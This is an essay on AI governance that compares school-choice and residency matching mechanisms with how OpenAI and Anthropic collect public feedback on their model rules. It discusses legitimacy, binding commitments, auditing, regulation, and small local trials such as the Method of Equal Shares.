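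The board will not take its final vote until April 13, 2027, and the new system will start with children who enroll for the 2028–29 school year, according to SFUSD (2026), the school district's own account. Every family would be guaranteed a seat near home and could still apply to citywide programs, such as language schools. The district also promises to invest in every neighborhood's schools, starting with those it has served worst.

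That promise matters more than the new assignment rule. In 2017 about three-quarters of the children with priority went to schools outside the low-scoring areas, and a guaranteed seat near home is worth less to them if the local school doesn't improve. The superintendent, Maria Su, said that "the school down the street should be a good option and a certain one". The new rule can guarantee a seat there but can't improve the school. Until local schools improve, families with enough money can still get the school they want by moving next to it.

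## What acceptance would require for AI feedback

School boards and transplant networks adopted matching systems and mostly followed the results. AI developers have asked tens of thousands of people what they want from AI, but the companies decide afterwards what to do with the answers. OpenAI changed some of its rules after consulting about 1,000 people in 2025. Anthropic has consulted experts, religious groups and its own users. No company promised beforehand to follow what people said in these exercises, so they were more like public hearings than school matches.

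### Who writes the rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. A few hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply to everyone. Developers and users can change defaults, such as the model's tone. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the document, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version.

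Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* credits Amanda Askell with most of the text and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of it, with help from other people and several Claude models. If Anthropic, its business customers and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making process settles the disagreement. The constitution mentions government regulation as a legitimate outside influence on those decisions.

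Both companies clearly have the power to decide, but the people affected may not think the companies have the right to. Boston's school committee was a public body, and parents could speak at a hearing before it voted. OpenAI has written that no single institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. But when it revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it described itself as writing the document and setting the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)). A user who objects can switch to another company's model, much as a hospital can stay out of a kidney exchange, but someone harmed by other people's use of the model has no such option.

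### Whether developers see a problem

Boston's officials had their own reason to want families to rank schools honestly. AI developers may have one too, since they seem to worry about their legitimacy. One of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to keep OpenAI's "license to operate". When Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, it asked how society would help companies decide which values are appropriate for AI.

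Dishonest feedback seems to worry developers less. OpenAI published a long list of limitations with its 2025 consultation, but the list didn't include strategic answers. That may be reasonable, since one participant among 1,000 had little hope of changing a rule. But it means that researchers who propose a strategyproof rule are offering to solve a problem developers may not think they have.

Baumeister and colleagues call a similar obstacle status quo bias. If a procedure seems to work and the people in charge like its results, they have little reason to replace it. They may not realize that better methods exist, because almost anyone can improvise a way to make a group decision. Researchers can explain the pitfalls or publicize cases where a procedure failed, though publicity tends to bring confrontation, as it did at first in Boston.

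### What people were asked and what changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with participants from 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Four responses form six pairs, so if that figure counts pairs, a typical participant disagreed with the model's ranking on about one pair per prompt, compared with about three expected from a random ranking.

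Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn them into proposed changes, OpenAI had a researcher read the responses and draft changes. Separately, a language model drafted changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical.

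No fixed rule led from the participants' rankings to the new text, so this was not a mechanism in the sense that a school match is. Two teams of reviewers could have started with the same rankings and written different texts. Nobody can prove that such a process is strategyproof, because its outcome depends on the reviewers' judgment.

Anthropic has consulted several groups of people separately, as it describes in Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026):

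| Exercise | Participants | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's consultation, 2025 | About 1,000 members of the public | Rankings and reasons, which led to some changes in the Model Spec |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Outside experts and earlier Claude models | Feedback during drafting |
| Anthropic's dialogues, reported in May 2026 | Scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | Views on questions raised by AI |
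| Anthropic's user survey, reported in 2026 | 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | What they wanted from AI |

When Anthropic announced the constitution, it did not list the changes that experts had prompted. The dialogues led to at least one experiment, in which Claude had a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments. The experiment came out of a discussion of how a mentor can act as an outside conscience (*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*). The user survey was by far the largest exercise but had the least to do with choosing rules. Many users wanted more time for life outside work, which gives little guidance on what a model should refuse to do.

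In 2023 Anthropic also tried something closer to a vote, asking about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues cite this work as more principled than the earlier ad hoc choice of principles.

### Binding the company to the result

OpenAI kept the freedom to decide which of its participants' judgments to adopt, whereas a school district doesn't read families' lists and then choose which ones to honor. OpenAI had a good reason to do this, because participants judged single cases without having to weigh one principle against another. For example, someone might approve of a model writing erotica without considering children's safety. The reviewers also had to consider dangers that individual conversations don't reveal, such as mass political manipulation.

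School districts deal with similar concerns by fixing seats and priorities in advance and then using the algorithm's assignments. An AI developer could likewise choose two defaults it considered safe, promise to adopt whichever one most participants preferred, and keep it until the next model. With only two options, a majority vote would also be strategyproof. The first questions settled this way would probably be minor, but the participants would decide them.

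A company could also promise less. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to consulting Askell and the latest Claude Opus model on every change to the constitution, and to saying publicly if it overrides either of them. A developer could make a similar promise to the public, to publish what most participants wanted and explain each decision to depart from it.

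Anthropic has already promised Claude that it will seek the model's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. It says only that it will "likely continue" to consult outside experts. Its public safety goals can also change, although Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

OpenAI firmly promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity, so it could presumably also make a promise about how it treats public input. Without one, participants can't count on a change lasting, because the company can remove it in the next revision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made the October 2026 revision because smarter models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026)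 points out that the revision also dropped whole sections telling models to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI regarded as style guidance.

### Advice simple enough for everyone

Boston could tell every family to list schools in order of preference. An AI developer would need a strategyproof training method before it could promise annotators that honest answers will always serve them best, and even then annotators would have to take the promise on trust.

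The rules are also hard to explain. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, but it still asked participants about examples instead of the document. This made the task easier, but participants couldn't tell what general rule their rankings would be used to support. If a participant ranked a short refusal above a long explanation because the explanation contained a mistake, a researcher who saw only the ranking might conclude that the participant likes short refusals.

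Asking for written reasons makes such misunderstandings less likely. It may also make simple advice possible, such as "pick the response you would want everyone to get, and say why". But a participant can rely on that advice only if she knows how the company will use her answer.

### A result that participants can check

OpenAI published the answers from participants in its consultation and keeps the Model Spec public, so a participant can check whether a change she wanted is there. It is harder for her to find out why OpenAI did or didn't make the change. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals to ask whether it had understood their answers correctly. It also concedes that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough, because people find such steps hard to interpret.

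Even if the change is in the document, the model may not follow it. OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind revisions, and a model that gives the right answers in training may behave differently in new situations. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models comply, and Anthropic promises to report gaps between Claude's behavior and the constitution. A parent can check much more easily, because she can see whether the school admits her child.

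Outside auditors could do some of the checking for participants. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is getting employee-like access to Anthropic to assess the safety of its systems. Auditors with similar access could confirm that a developer had trained its model on the option that won a vote. Boston's experience suggests that someone should check, since a detail in the city's school assignment software canceled out the neighborhood priority for years.

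### What participants gain

People have little reason to spend an hour on a consultation about an AI model unless they enjoy it, are paid for it or feel strongly about the subject, because those who ignore it get the same model as those who take part. By contrast, a medical student who stays out of the residency match gives up her chance at nearly all residency jobs.

She can also change many of the defaults herself. OpenAI lets users choose a model's tone, level of detail and even point of view, within safety limits. People therefore have the strongest reason to want a collective say over the hard rules, which no user can change. But OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the hard rules.

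This makes sense when a mistake could be deadly, because most people know little about subjects like the risks of biological weapons. It makes less sense for rules that protect private information, which the October revision emphasizes more at the top of the hierarchy. Members of the public can judge those rules at least as well as they can judge a model's tone.

### Whether having a say brings acceptance

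Conitzer and colleagues expect principled ways of combining feedback to produce "broader buy-in." Their expectation depends on two different claims. One is that people accept a system more readily when more of them have had a say in it. The other is that they accept it more readily when a sound rule combines their views.

The claim about having a say is plausible. Research on courts and workplaces has often found that people take an unwelcome decision better if they had a chance to speak first. But they may resent being asked if they find out that their answers made no difference, and a company that keeps the final say runs that risk.

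Matching systems give less support to the claim about the rule. Many San Francisco parents disliked their school match even though it was strategyproof. Explaining a rule may not help much either, since learning how deferred acceptance works barely helped people understand why they could safely report their true preferences.

OpenAI's consultation can't settle the matter, because it measured whether people agreed with the rules, not whether they accepted them. Participants' rankings matched the Model Spec about 80 percent of the time, though most participants presumably had no part in writing it. Acceptance matters most for the other 20 percent, where the rules go against what a person wants.

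An experiment could test both claims. Researchers would let half of the participants vote on a model's default behavior, and would explain the voting rule to half of the voters and half of the non-voters. Everyone would then use the same model, and the researchers would ask participants whether they were willing to keep using it and whether they thought the developer had decided fairly.

The most important answers would come from people who had wanted a different default. If 1,000 people took part and 60 percent got the default they wanted, only 400 would be disappointed, or about 100 in each of the four groups. A difference of 10 percentage points between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance, so a convincing experiment would need several thousand people. That is more than OpenAI consulted in 2025, but far fewer than Anthropic surveyed.

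### Public pressure, law and competition

Outsiders could force an AI developer to give up its authority, so it may not need to do so voluntarily. Critics have already started to press the companies. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* took up Anthropic's invitation to critique the constitution and recommended tying its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Critics can also judge a company by its own standards, as the economists did in Boston. Anthropic's constitution gives weight to the "fairness, inclusiveness, and legitimacy" of the process that leads to a future with powerful AI, so critics can fairly ask whether the process for writing the constitution has those qualities. This pressure can make a company recognize a problem, but the company can still ignore the advice.

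The law could bind a developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would require developers to test their most capable models, disclose the results and answer to the government. But these proposals aim to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks. They could help decide whether a model is safe to release, but not how it should discuss abortion or religion, topics on which people's values differ most.

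Speed is also a problem. Edelman and colleagues observe that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes quickly. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior no more than three months ahead, so if a legislature tried to write such rules itself, they would always be out of date.

A law about procedure would avoid much of this difficulty. England banned Boston-type mechanisms but left local authorities to run their own admissions. A legislature could similarly require AI developers to put certain defaults to a vote, or to explain publicly why they rejected what most people wanted. It wouldn't have to update the law every time a company changed its model.

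Competition is probably the weakest substitute for a public authority. It gives developers a reason to please their users, but the easiest way to do that is to let each user adjust her own model, which does nothing for people affected by how others use AI. A company that bound itself to a public vote might also lose customers to a rival that hadn't. The Boston school committee didn't face that risk when it adopted deferred acceptance, because it set the rule for all the city's public schools.

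### Starting small

Baumeister and colleagues also describe two obstacles that come from the nature of collective decisions. The stakes are often high and no method is perfect, so researchers hesitate to recommend one and the people affected may push back. Officials may also regard academics as idealists who don't understand practical problems. For both obstacles, they suggest starting with a small local problem and building on personal contacts.

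The main example is the Method of Equal Shares, a voting rule for deciding which local projects a city should pay for. Suppose 100 residents vote on how to spend $100,000, and every project costs $10,000. Sixty residents support ten road projects, and the other 40 support four park projects. The usual method funds the projects with the most votes, so it spends everything on roads. The Method of Equal Shares gives each resident control of $1,000, so the road supporters can pay for six of their projects and the park supporters can pay for all four of theirs.

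Wieliczka, a small Polish city on the outskirts of Kraków, was the first to adopt the method. Its officials already knew some of the researchers and tried the method only in an experimental vote on environmental projects. After that vote succeeded, other cities became more willing to use it. Some wanted to keep well-organized groups from capturing a large share of the budget, as had happened under the usual method. One city hired a software company to build the method into its own system so it could continue without the researchers' help.

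A hospital or university that provides one AI assistant for all its staff could be the equivalent of Wieliczka. Its managers have the authority to choose the assistant's settings and may already be hearing complaints about them. They could let the staff vote on a narrow question, such as whether the assistant should give short or detailed answers by default, and promise to keep the winning setting for a year. The staff would know how to vote, could see the result in their daily work, and would benefit from a setting that suited most of them.

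Such a trial would not solve the hardest problem. A hospital's staff already accept their employer's authority in such matters, but the users of a public chatbot live under many governments and share no institution that could hold a vote and make the developer honor it. Still, if several organizations ran such votes without trouble, a developer would find it harder to argue that binding itself to a result was impractical.
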